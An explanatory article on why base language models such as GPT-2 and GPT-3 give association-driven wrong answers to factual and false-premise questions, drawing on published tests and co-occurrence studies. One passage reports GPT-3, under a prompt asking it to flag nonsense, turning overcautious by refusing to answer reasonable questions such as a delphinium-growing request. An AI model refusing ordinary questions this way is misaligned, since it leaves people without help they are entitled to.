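# Why base language models answer factual questions by association: the president in 1492 and similar errors

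## What a base language model does with a question

A language model is a program that takes some opening words and assigns probabilities to what comes next. It can write whole pages by repeating that step. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are well-documented early examples. The chatbots most people use are tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further on example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards until they behave like an assistant.

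Base models make a characteristic kind of factual error through association, a learned tendency for one word or name to make another more likely, whether or not the fact in question links them. For example, an early base model asked "Who was president of the United States in 1492?" is likely to name Christopher Columbus, whose name often appears near that date in the training text, or George Washington, because of his association with the office. The correct answer is that nobody was, because the country did not exist for nearly three more centuries.

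The 1492 question is an illustration. No published transcript of that exact exchange has turned up, so "Columbus" and "Washington" are predictions of what a base model would print. The closest recorded exchanges are in Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, where GPT-3 named William Penn as president in 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I as president in 1600.

### What training rewards

The unit a model reads and predicts is the token, which may be a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced it. Frequent words tend to have a token to themselves, while rare words take several. At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and those probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole passage x, made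 of tokens s₁ to sₙ, is the product of the steps:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in real text and receives a penalty, called the loss, based on the token that came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same token would get a higher probability next time. GPT-2's pretraining used 40 gigabytes of internet text.

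That formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. Suppose ten pages in the training text contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and that seven continue with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". (Assume each city is one token and the pages are otherwise alike.) A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 is much closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39 because it gives Sydney such a low probability and three of the pages say Sydney. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, including its mistakes.

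True statements still have an advantage. Writers mostly agree on who was president in 1955, and where they agree, predicting the text well and getting the fact right come to the same thing. This is why base models answer so many questions correctly. But the advantage depends on what people happened to write. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts it, pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements, and the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. (The research paper of the same name, *Why language models hallucinate*, proves that this kind of training would lead to errors even if the text contained none.)

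GPT-2's developers did not select its training pages for accuracy either. Radford and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. They took this as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. This is a reasonable way to find readable prose, and the resulting model wrote fluently. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

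### How a probability becomes a flat statement

A trained model produces a list of probabilities, and a separate step, decoding, turns the list into words. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, often from a restricted set, such as the k most likely tokens in "top-k" sampling. Radford and colleagues used greedy decoding when they tested GPT-2 on translation, and top-k with k = 2 for summaries, where it reduced repetition. Decoding adds the chosen token to the text, and the model then computes a new list for the next token.

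After the 1492 question, a base model might, to use invented figures, assign a 40% probability to Columbus, 25% to Washington and 10% to the opening of a sentence such as "There was no president", with the rest spread over other names. Greedy decoding would print Columbus on every run. Sampling would print each answer about as often as its probability, so the correction would appear in about one run out of ten. Someone reading a single run would see only one answer, without its probability.

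That sentence also reads as more certain than the 40% probability behind it, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the first token or two of the name. After "Christopher", "Columbus" is almost certain, and the words that follow, "was president of the United States in 1492", are easy to predict because they repeat the question. An unsure human writer might add "probably", but a base model adds it only where the surrounding text makes a hedge likely, and short answers to trivia questions seldom contain one. GPT-2 gave a probability of 59.6% to Sun Tzu as the author of *The Art of War* and 59.2% to California as the largest American state by land area. The second answer is wrong (the largest is Alaska), but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording.

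### Why a question gets an answer at all

A base model continues a question as it would any other text. The most likely continuation depends on the kind of page the question seems to come from. An answer might follow a lone trivia question, but so might another quiz question, four multiple-choice options, or a forum user's complaint that the question has been asked before.

People who wanted answers from GPT-3 therefore wrote the opening text themselves. Lacker used a prompt (the text that a model is given to continue) suggested by OpenAI. It contains five questions with human-written answers. Two of the questions ask who was president in 1955 and who was president before George W. Bush. The user's question goes after these examples, so the most likely continuation is a sixth answer in the same style.

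GPT-2's developers similarly put example questions and answers ahead of each test question so that the model would produce short answers. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after an article. When they removed it, the model's score for overlap with reference summaries fell by 6.4 points. Such cues work because many web pages follow the same patterns. GPT-2's training text, for instance, contained many sentences in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to do such tasks simply because doing them improves its predictions.

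Besides setting the format, the examples in a prompt affect whether the model answers a question or objects to it. All five questions in OpenAI's default prompt make sense, and each gets a direct answer in a full sentence. The prompt has no examples of objecting to a question or admitting to not knowing, so it favors answering the 1492 question with a name. Lacker warned that GPT-3's behavior "can change drastically with different prompts", and pointed to a prompt by Nick Cammarata that did handle nonsense questions. A GPT-3 transcript is thus evidence about the model and the prompt together, and a silly answer may not be the best the model could do.

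A base model's tendency to simply continue text is easier to see when the prompt contains no examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, gives a completion from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger base model that Meta released in 2024. The prompt was "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with "George W. Bush", then named Jeb Bush as governor of Florida in 2006 and John McCain as an Arizona senator who later lost to Obama. It went on to produce a news item about a presidential order on faith-based organizations, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, what looks like a search query about plant-breeding rights, and an encyclopedia-style entry stating that 2009 was a common year starting on Thursday.

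Much of this is accurate. Jeb Bush was governor of Florida in 2006, and 2009 did start on a Thursday. But nothing in the text indicates that the first three words had already settled the question. Each piece is loosely connected to what came before it by a surname, a year or an office, and the same process produced both the correct name and the drift away from the question. This is only one completion, chosen to make a point, but it shows that a base model can get a fact right without doing anything we would normally call answering.

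Lambert compares it with the response from Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base. The response identifies George W. Bush as president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. Two kinds of training account for most of the difference. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of requests followed by good responses, so that a response becomes the usual continuation of a request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the model on whole responses, making the ones people prefer more likely than the ones they reject. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on an early tuned version of GPT-3, reports that the original GPT-3 could also summarize code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting.

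The difference between the two types of model has since narrowed a little. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, notes that base models are becoming more flexible because of better data mixtures and "midtraining", an extra stage between pretraining and tuning. A recent base model may well respond to a bare question more readily than GPT-3 did.

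### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but produced something else, or because the question has no true answer of the kind requested.

A count of right and wrong answers doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the key name or date, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if most of the model's responses to either task were correct. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. In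 one of their examples, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club.

The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning first recovered a good part of the facts it had failed to recall, which would be hard to explain if they were missing. Small models often failed to store the facts in the first place. Gemma 3, a family of Google models with downloadable weights, failed to store 85% of the facts at one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 23% at 27 billion.

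These percentages do not apply directly to early base models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are tuned, and the test for recall was strict because a model had to succeed on all four questions. Still, GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its developers had removed all Wikipedia pages from its training text to avoid overlap with their tests. A large share of GPT-2's wrong answers probably occurred because it had not learned the facts.

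"Who was president in 1492?" is a false-premise question because it assumes that the United States had a president that year. It therefore has no correct answer, whereas Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark so that every question has exactly one. Ignorance does not explain the 1492 answer, since a model could recall every president and their dates perfectly and still have no one to name. The right response is to object to the question, drawing on other facts, such as that the country declared independence in 1776 and Washington took office in 1789.

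An early base model may well have stored those facts too. In the same transcripts, GPT-3 correctly named Thomas Jefferson as president in 1801 and wrongly named Elizabeth I as president in 1600. But next-token prediction includes no step that compares the date in a question with the date of the country's founding before the model produces a name. More text about presidents would not add that step. For the model to answer the 1492 question correctly, "There was no president" has to become a more likely continuation than "Christopher".

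## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered

Two early tests recorded base models' answers in enough detail to examine the mistakes one by one. OpenAI ran the first on GPT-2 in 2019. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, ran the second on GPT-3 in July 2020.

### GPT-2's most confident answers

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with reference answers from Wikipedia. GPT-2 couldn't look anything up, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. The prompt included examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

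GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly. The smallest model in the paper, less than a tenth of GPT-2's size, got no more than 1.0%, a score that a program can reach by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as the same name for every "who" question. Systems that searched documents for the answer scored 30 to 50% at the time. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, though he thought he deserved three more. Later base models did far better. Codesota's *Natural Questions* leaderboard lists 39.9% for LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023.

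Although GPT-2 was usually wrong, its probabilities were a good guide to when it was right. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it got 63.1% right. Radford and colleagues also published its 30 most confident answers, of which they marked 22 right and eight wrong. The average probability of those 30 answers is about 59%, which would predict about 18 right. So GPT-2's probabilities were not inflated here, and may even have been a little low, though with 30 questions a gap of four could easily be chance. (Agreement between probability and accuracy goes by the name of calibration.)

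Six of the eight wrong answers have a strong link to something in the question but miss the relation it asked about:

| Question, shortened | GPT-2's answer | Probability | The link | What the question asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US state by land area | California | 59.2% | Largest state by population | Area (Alaska) |
| State on Montana's western border | Montana | 52.3% | A state, and already in the question | A neighbor (Idaho) |
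| Actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones* | Peter Dinklage | 52.1% | A star of the same series | The actor in that role (Liam Cunningham) |
| Who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve | Janet Yellen | 51.5% | She was the chair | The person who appoints the chair (the president) |
| Most MVP awards in the NBA | Michael Jordan | 50.2% | A famous player who won five | The highest count (Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six) |
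| Actor who played John Connor in the original *Terminator* | Arnold Schwarzenegger | 45.2% | The star of the film | The actor in that role (there was none) |

The Yellen answer is perhaps the clearest example. GPT-2's training text included pages linked up to December 2017, when Janet Yellen was still chair of the Federal Reserve, so text about the position would often have named her. Her name would have been the right answer to "Who is the chair of the Federal Reserve?" The actual question was who appoints the chair, and the word "appoints" didn't change GPT-2's prediction enough to produce the right answer.

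The Montana answer is cruder, since it just repeats a name from the question. Radford and colleagues noticed something similar when they tested GPT-2 on reading comprehension. It often answered "who" questions about a document with a name from the document.

John Connor has not been born yet in the 1984 film, and no actor plays him, so the question about him has a false premise. Whoever typed it was probably thinking of the sequel. It is the question in the list most similar to asking who was president in 1492. GPT-2 answered with the name most closely tied to the film.

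One of the two remaining answers was "parthenogenesis", for the type of reproduction that green algae exemplify. Parthenogenesis is a type of reproduction, but the question is too garbled to reveal much. The other was "A", for the most common blood type in Sweden. Its confidence, 70.6%, was the highest of any answer marked wrong, but it may well have been right. Guinness World Records' *Commonest blood group* lists group O as the most common worldwide, at 46%, but group A as predominant in some areas, including Norway, Sweden's neighbor. If group A also predominates in Sweden, GPT-2 answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly. An exact-match test would also have rejected "A" if the reference answer was "A positive".

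Association could also explain many of the right answers. GPT-2 named Aaron Rodgers as the Green Bay Packers' quarterback (81.1%) and Mark Shuttleworth as the founder of the Ubuntu project (82.0%). Each is also the name most closely tied to the subject, so a model that ignored "quarterback" and "founder" might have done just as well. The errors are more informative because in those cases the familiar name is not the correct answer.

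The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-2 gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4% when asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but only 45.7% when asked who proposed evolution in 1859 "as the basis of biological development". Both questions refer to the same man and book, but only the first contains the title, which often appears next to his name.

These 30 answers are a small and unusual sample. GPT-2 got about 96% of all the questions wrong, in many cases probably because it had not learned the answer, and Radford and colleagues did not publish its other answers. However, the published list shows that association errors were common among the answers GPT-2 was most confident about.

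### GPT-3's presidents before 1789

Lacker wanted to know how close GPT-3 came to passing for a human, so he went looking for questions that would trip it up. He put each one after OpenAI's default prompt for questions and answers. That prompt covers five subjects, in this order:

1. life expectancy in the United States
2. the president in 1955
3. that president's party
4. the president before George W. Bush
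5. the winner of the 1995 World Series

None of the human-written answers rejects its question. The second, "Dwight D. Eisenhower was president of the United States in 1955", also provides a template that GPT-3 can reuse for another year by changing only the name and the date.

For 1801 this worked, and GPT-3 correctly named Thomas Jefferson. Lacker then asked about four years in which there was no United States. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* records these answers:

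| Year | GPT-3's "president" | The person's actual position |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | William Penn | Founder and proprietor of Pennsylvania |
| 1650 | Richard Bennett | Virginia politician, governor of the colony from 1652 |
| 1620 | James I | King of England, including its colony in Virginia |
| 1600 | Elizabeth I | Queen of England, which had claims but no surviving colony in North America |

Lacker found these answers fascinating and wrote that "in a sense, they are good guesses". All four people held power at about the right time over something connected with the future United States. If he had asked who was in charge of part of that territory in 1700, "William Penn" would have been a reasonable answer, since Penn was living in Pennsylvania that year. GPT-3 had used the year, the place and the idea of a head of government to narrow the possible names to a few. The only condition these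 people failed was being president of the United States, which nobody could have met in those years.

GPT-3 also never answered "George Washington", although few names are more closely tied to the presidency. The year seems to have influenced its answers more than the office did. If so, Columbus is a more likely answer for 1492 than Washington. Queen Isabella of Castile is another candidate, since she sponsored his voyage and, like James and Elizabeth, was a reigning monarch. But four answers by one model to one prompt are weak evidence for this.

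The four answers may not be independent either. Lacker asked follow-up questions such as "Why?", which make sense only if the earlier exchanges were still in the prompt. If he asked about all four years in one session, by the time he got to 1650 GPT-3 was continuing a text in which William Penn had already been president. Such a text is likely to contain more colonial presidents. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* similarly argued that, in a comparable set of trick questions, the first bad answer made later ones more likely.

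GPT-3 answered questions about the future much as it did questions about the past. When Lacker asked who won the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, none of which had been played yet, it answered each time with the New York Yankees, who have won far more titles than any other team. He also asked nonsense questions, and GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and, when he asked, that it understood the questions.

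GPT-3 could still give negative answers. When Lacker asked in the same test whether any animals have three legs, it replied that there are none. A question that begins "Are there any" is often followed by "No", while one that begins "Who was president" is nearly always followed by a name.

### Prompts that allow an objection

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker on Twitter that everything depended on the text before the conversation. He wrote that GPT-3 is "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". He therefore added an introduction and two examples of nonsense questions to Lacker's prompt. The introduction described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had been getting GPT-3 to express doubt in similar ways, called prompts like this "uncertainty prompts".

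Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, looked at the probabilities behind the new answers. When Sabeti asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 35.91% as the first token, followed by "A" at 17.50%. When Sabeti typed in the "A" by hand, GPT-3 completed the sentence as "A quoit has two bonks." GPT-3 could still produce either the objection or the made-up answer, but a few lines of text had made the objection about twice as likely, without any change to the network itself.

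Sabeti pointed out that a good answer can prove GPT-3 is able to do something, but a bad one can't prove the opposite. GPT-3 had learned something about the difference between sense and nonsense, but nothing in OpenAI's default prompt led it to apply this.

Sabeti then ran a larger test, with 13 examples in the prompt, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it accepted was about how to calculate the volume of a square, a mistake that people make too.

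Some of the false alarms also seem to come from association. GPT-3 initially rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" in the prompt were nonsense, and added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered the question correctly, and "yo" dropped out of the ten most likely first tokens. When the prompt included another nonsense example, about how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 also rejected the sensible question "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because it associated the words "Hawaii" and "rainbows" with nonsense.

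The score of 29 out of 36 therefore somewhat overstates how well GPT-3 did. It includes the hard drive question as a success because GPT-3 got it right after the fix, and it leaves out eight sensible questions that Sabeti wrote to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of those eight.

It also had trouble distinguishing nonsense questions from sensible ones it couldn't answer. It could not have known the answers to ten of the sensible questions, and it responded to five of those by telling the user to be real, including when asked what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. It answered some of the others confidently, saying for example that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055.

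### Davis's trial

In 2022, Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3's answers to their nonsense questions revealed a "mind-boggling hollowness". In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong user called rictic prompted GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 reliably distinguished the two kinds.

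Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, he wrote questions that were odd but meaningful. He also added a third option to the prompt, which now instructed GPT-3 to answer if it could, say "I don't know" if the question made sense but it could not answer, and say "yo be real" only to pure nonsense. The prompt included one example of each.

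Davis published all 25 questions he tried with this prompt. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" to 14 and "yo be real" to four, and answered the remaining seven, five of them correctly. His suspicion was partly right, since three of the four "yo be real" replies went to meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The fourth seems appropriate, because the question asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. When Davis asked for the name of Amos's mother, GPT-3 replied "I don't know". Davis concluded that, on this very small sample, GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at separating the three categories but was "certainly not reliable".

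Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, which did not mention "I don't know". The model now gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously answered with "I don't know". Davis did not publish these results in detail, but they suggest that the model made up many of its answers because the prompt gave it no alternative. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. A commenter on rictic's post noted that OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt now used the reply "Unknown".

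As a side effect, GPT-3 became too cautious. It said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) reports that a prompt telling GPT-3 to point out illogical questions led it to object to a reasonable one. When a user who was having trouble growing delphiniums asked for advice, GPT-3 called the question illogical because it assumed that the person being asked was an expert.

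These later trials are weaker evidence about base models than Cammarata's and Sabeti's because Rictic used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Davis probably used it too, since he used the default settings on OpenAI's website at about the same time. GPT-3's answers had changed by then. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes asking GPT-3 again about a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had earlier explained the correlation with talk of corn and krill prices, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for it.

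Another commenter on rictic's post argued that nonsense is far easier to spot when it is announced in advance. The commenter guessed that one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, and that the announcement raises the expected share to one in three. At one in three, a model can become 80% sure that a question is nonsense from evidence that is eight times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. An odd pair of words might be enough. At one in 10,000, the evidence would have to be about 40,000 times as likely. Lacker's prompt, with its five sensible questions, left GPT-3 close to the one-in-10,000 case. On this view, success with a "yo be real" prompt shows some ability to detect nonsense, but much less than a model would need to object unprompted.

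Sabeti did not ask about presidents in 1700 or 1600, so we can't tell from that test whether the new prompt would have prevented Lacker's answers. In the closest test, commenters on rictic's post asked text-davinci-002 when the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa was built. No such tunnel exists, and none of the three replies invented a date. With rictic's prompt, GPT-3 answered "Yo be real". With "don't know" added as an option, it gave that answer. Another commenter had the software generate 20 replies and keep the most probable one, which was that there was no record of such a tunnel.

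GPT-3 did worse on questions that depend on comparing dates. Davis asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, and GPT-3 replied "I don't know" to both. The answer to both is no, because Charlemagne died in 814, nearly seven centuries before Columbus's crews came across tobacco in the Americas, and Lincoln gave his speech more than two thousand years after Homer. GPT-3 very likely had the facts needed to work this out, as it did for the question about the president in 1600. When allowed to say "I don't know", it no longer made up an answer, but it still didn't compare the dates.

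## How word statistics in the training text become answers

When Lacker asked GPT-3 who was president in 1700, it named someone who roughly fit both clues in the question, the year and the office. A toy model of the 1492 question, with invented numbers, shows how a system could produce such answers just by adding up associations.

Suppose there are only four possible answers. Each gets points for how strongly the training text links it with 1492, for how strongly the text links it with the presidency, and for being a name, the usual form of an answer to a "who" question.

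| Answer | Year | Office | Format | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Columbus | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 86.7% |
| George Washington | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11.7% |
| Ferdinand of Spain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.6% |
| "There was none" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

The last column comes from the softmax, the formula that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

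probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ (e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁴ + e⁰)

The probability of Columbus is 2,981 ÷ 3,440, or about 87%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A lead of two points makes Columbus about seven times as likely as Washington, and a lead of eight makes him about 3,000 times as likely as the denial.

Columbus has the highest total even though he gets no points for the office. A correct answer must meet both conditions, but when the points are added, a strong link to the year can make up for having no link to the presidency. A rule that required both links would reject all three names.

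The denial scores low because people rarely write text in which a denial follows a question like this. Anyone who knows that the United States didn't exist in 1492 has no reason to ask who its president was, and quiz writers choose questions that have answers, so a name nearly always follows. A prompt with examples of objections, like Cammarata's, can partly make up for this. If the examples added nine points to the denial's score and left every name's score unchanged, the denial's probability would rise from 0.03% to about 70%.

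Real models are more complicated than the toy model. They score tokens instead of whole answers, many components of the network contribute to each score, and some contributions depend on combinations of clues. The toy model also gives Columbus a higher probability than GPT-2 gave any of its published wrong answers.

### Which statistics models use

To find out whether real models do something similar, researchers can compare their answers with counts from the training text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, distinguished three ways in which such counts could complete a sentence like "Barack Obama was born in":

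- **Exact match:** the model has seen this very sentence and repeats its ending.
- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the place that appears most often with "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the place that appears most often with Obama, whatever the sentence says about him.

Obama was born in Honolulu, but the place that appeared most often with him in the models' training text was Chicago, where he began his political career. Answering the 1492 question with "Washington" because it mentions the president would resemble the second method, and answering "Columbus" because it mentions the year would resemble the third.

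A correlation between counts and answers wouldn't show that the counts cause the answers, because true facts also make words appear together. Paris and France share so many sentences partly because Paris is the capital. The cleanest test would be to change the counts and retrain the model, but this was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a diagram of which factors influence which, and used it to compare cases that were alike in the other relevant factors. For subject-object co-occurrence, they measured how much more often the model chose the word that appeared most often with a subject than the word that appeared second most often.

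They also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", sentences that call for the same type of answer but state a different relation. For example, they changed "is located in" to "is located next to the border with". A model that uses the relation should usually change its answer, while a model that relies only on the subject would keep it.

The results, in percentage points, include these:

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
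|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| Average of 25 other BERT-base models | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

For comparison, a program that always chose the word that appeared most often with the subject would score 100 in the last column, and one that always gave the correct answer would score 0.23. So co-occurrence influenced these models, but it was far from the only influence. RoBERTa, which has a similar design, relied more on the pattern than on the subject.

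The effect also varied greatly between types of fact. Across the 25 BERT-base models, the average subject-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals and 57.7 for manufacturers, but only 1.9 for places of birth. The Obama example therefore illustrates the idea, but it involves a type of fact for which the effect was small.

Unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3, these models fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it, so the percentages do not carry over directly. The method also assumes that the diagram includes every factor that matters, which nobody can check from the data.

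### How often the right answer appears

Co-occurrence can help a model as well as mislead it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large collections. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

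The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The rest only mentioned both names or were included because a name was misidentified. The count is therefore a better measure of how often the names appear together than of how often the text states the fact.

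Questions about rare facts were hard for models only when they had to rely on what they had learned in training. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models followed the same trend when the prompt included the right paragraph.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that had been too expensive for Elazar's group. They took 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30% of the training text), and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with the same model trained on the full text, it was much less accurate on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy changed little on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full text already got most of those wrong.

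This is strong evidence that the deleted documents had produced the correct answers, because the researchers changed the training text itself. But it can't show whether the model used plain statements of the fact or just the frequent pairing of two names, since the deletion removed both.

The paper also projected that a model like BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That now looks far too pessimistic, because the strongest models in the test by Calderon and colleagues had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts it covered. However, that was a different test, and many of its facts may be more common than those in the paper's questions.

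### When another word appears more often

If frequent word pairs help a model get facts right, they should also cause errors when the wrong word is in the more frequent pair. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for such errors in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open base models similar to GPT-3 but with at most six billion parameters. Both models' training text is public, so Kang and Choi could count the documents in which two words appear together.

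Their best-known example is a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" only 19 times. That example is hypothetical, but GPT-J made real mistakes of the same kind:

| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) | Correct answer (shared documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London (246) | Detroit (19) |
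| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France (3,420) | Belgium (87) |
| Place of Yutaka Abe's death | Tokyo (43) | Kyoto (14) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google (5,167) | Nokia (1,744) |

In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the wrong word appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. The other 62% need another explanation, because a simple count would not have favored the wrong word.

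The share rose to 95% for facts whose correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count than a correct answer with a count close to zero. The particular wrong answers GPT-J chose are more telling. On these questions, its answers appeared in an average of about 26% of the documents that mention the subject, while the correct answers appeared in about 1%. Random picks from the possible cities or companies would rarely appear with the subject that often.

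Kang and Choi also wrote a program that ignores the question's meaning and chooses whichever candidate shares the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to suitable ones, such as the correct answers to other questions of the same type, the program got about 60% right, matching GPT-J's score. A respectable score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what "capital of" or "owned by" means, although the result doesn't prove that GPT-J was doing the same thing as the program.

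Training GPT-J further on facts of this kind improved its overall accuracy, but the model still did much worse on facts that had been rare in pretraining. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, although Kang and Choi had to use GPT-J's training text as a stand-in for theirs, which OpenAI has not released.

### Newer models

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed this relation over the course of training by testing six saved versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, starting from one at 5,000 training steps. Each tenfold increase in a fact's frequency raised the model's chance of recalling it by about the same amount. This relation emerged early in pretraining.

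*LMEnt* (2025) found, however, that a model kept forgetting some facts during training while it learned others. The study checked the model's knowledge every 20,000 steps and compared it with how often each subject and its answer had appeared together since the previous check. The model learned the highest percentage of new facts in the last interval.

It is less clear whether stronger models still err toward frequent words. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested models on the identification codes of concepts in ontologies, which are formal catalogs of the terms in a field. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give answers common on the web. GPT-3.5 had only a slight tendency to do this, and GPT-4 had none.

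Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, reached a more negative conclusion using multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied the fame of the three wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the hardest version, every wrong option was more famous than the correct one. They report that when five models missed questions in this version that they could otherwise answer, they chose a more famous option 99.8% of the time. We can learn very little from that figure, because none of the wrong options was less famous than the correct one.

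Giving small open models three famous wrong options often made no difference to their accuracy or even improved it. Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones, and Gemma 2 9B went from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. But one very famous wrong option alongside two moderately famous ones lowered the scores of four small open models by three to six points.

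Larger models lost accuracy with three famous options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Famous names thus still had a measurable effect on 2025 models, but the models answered most questions correctly.

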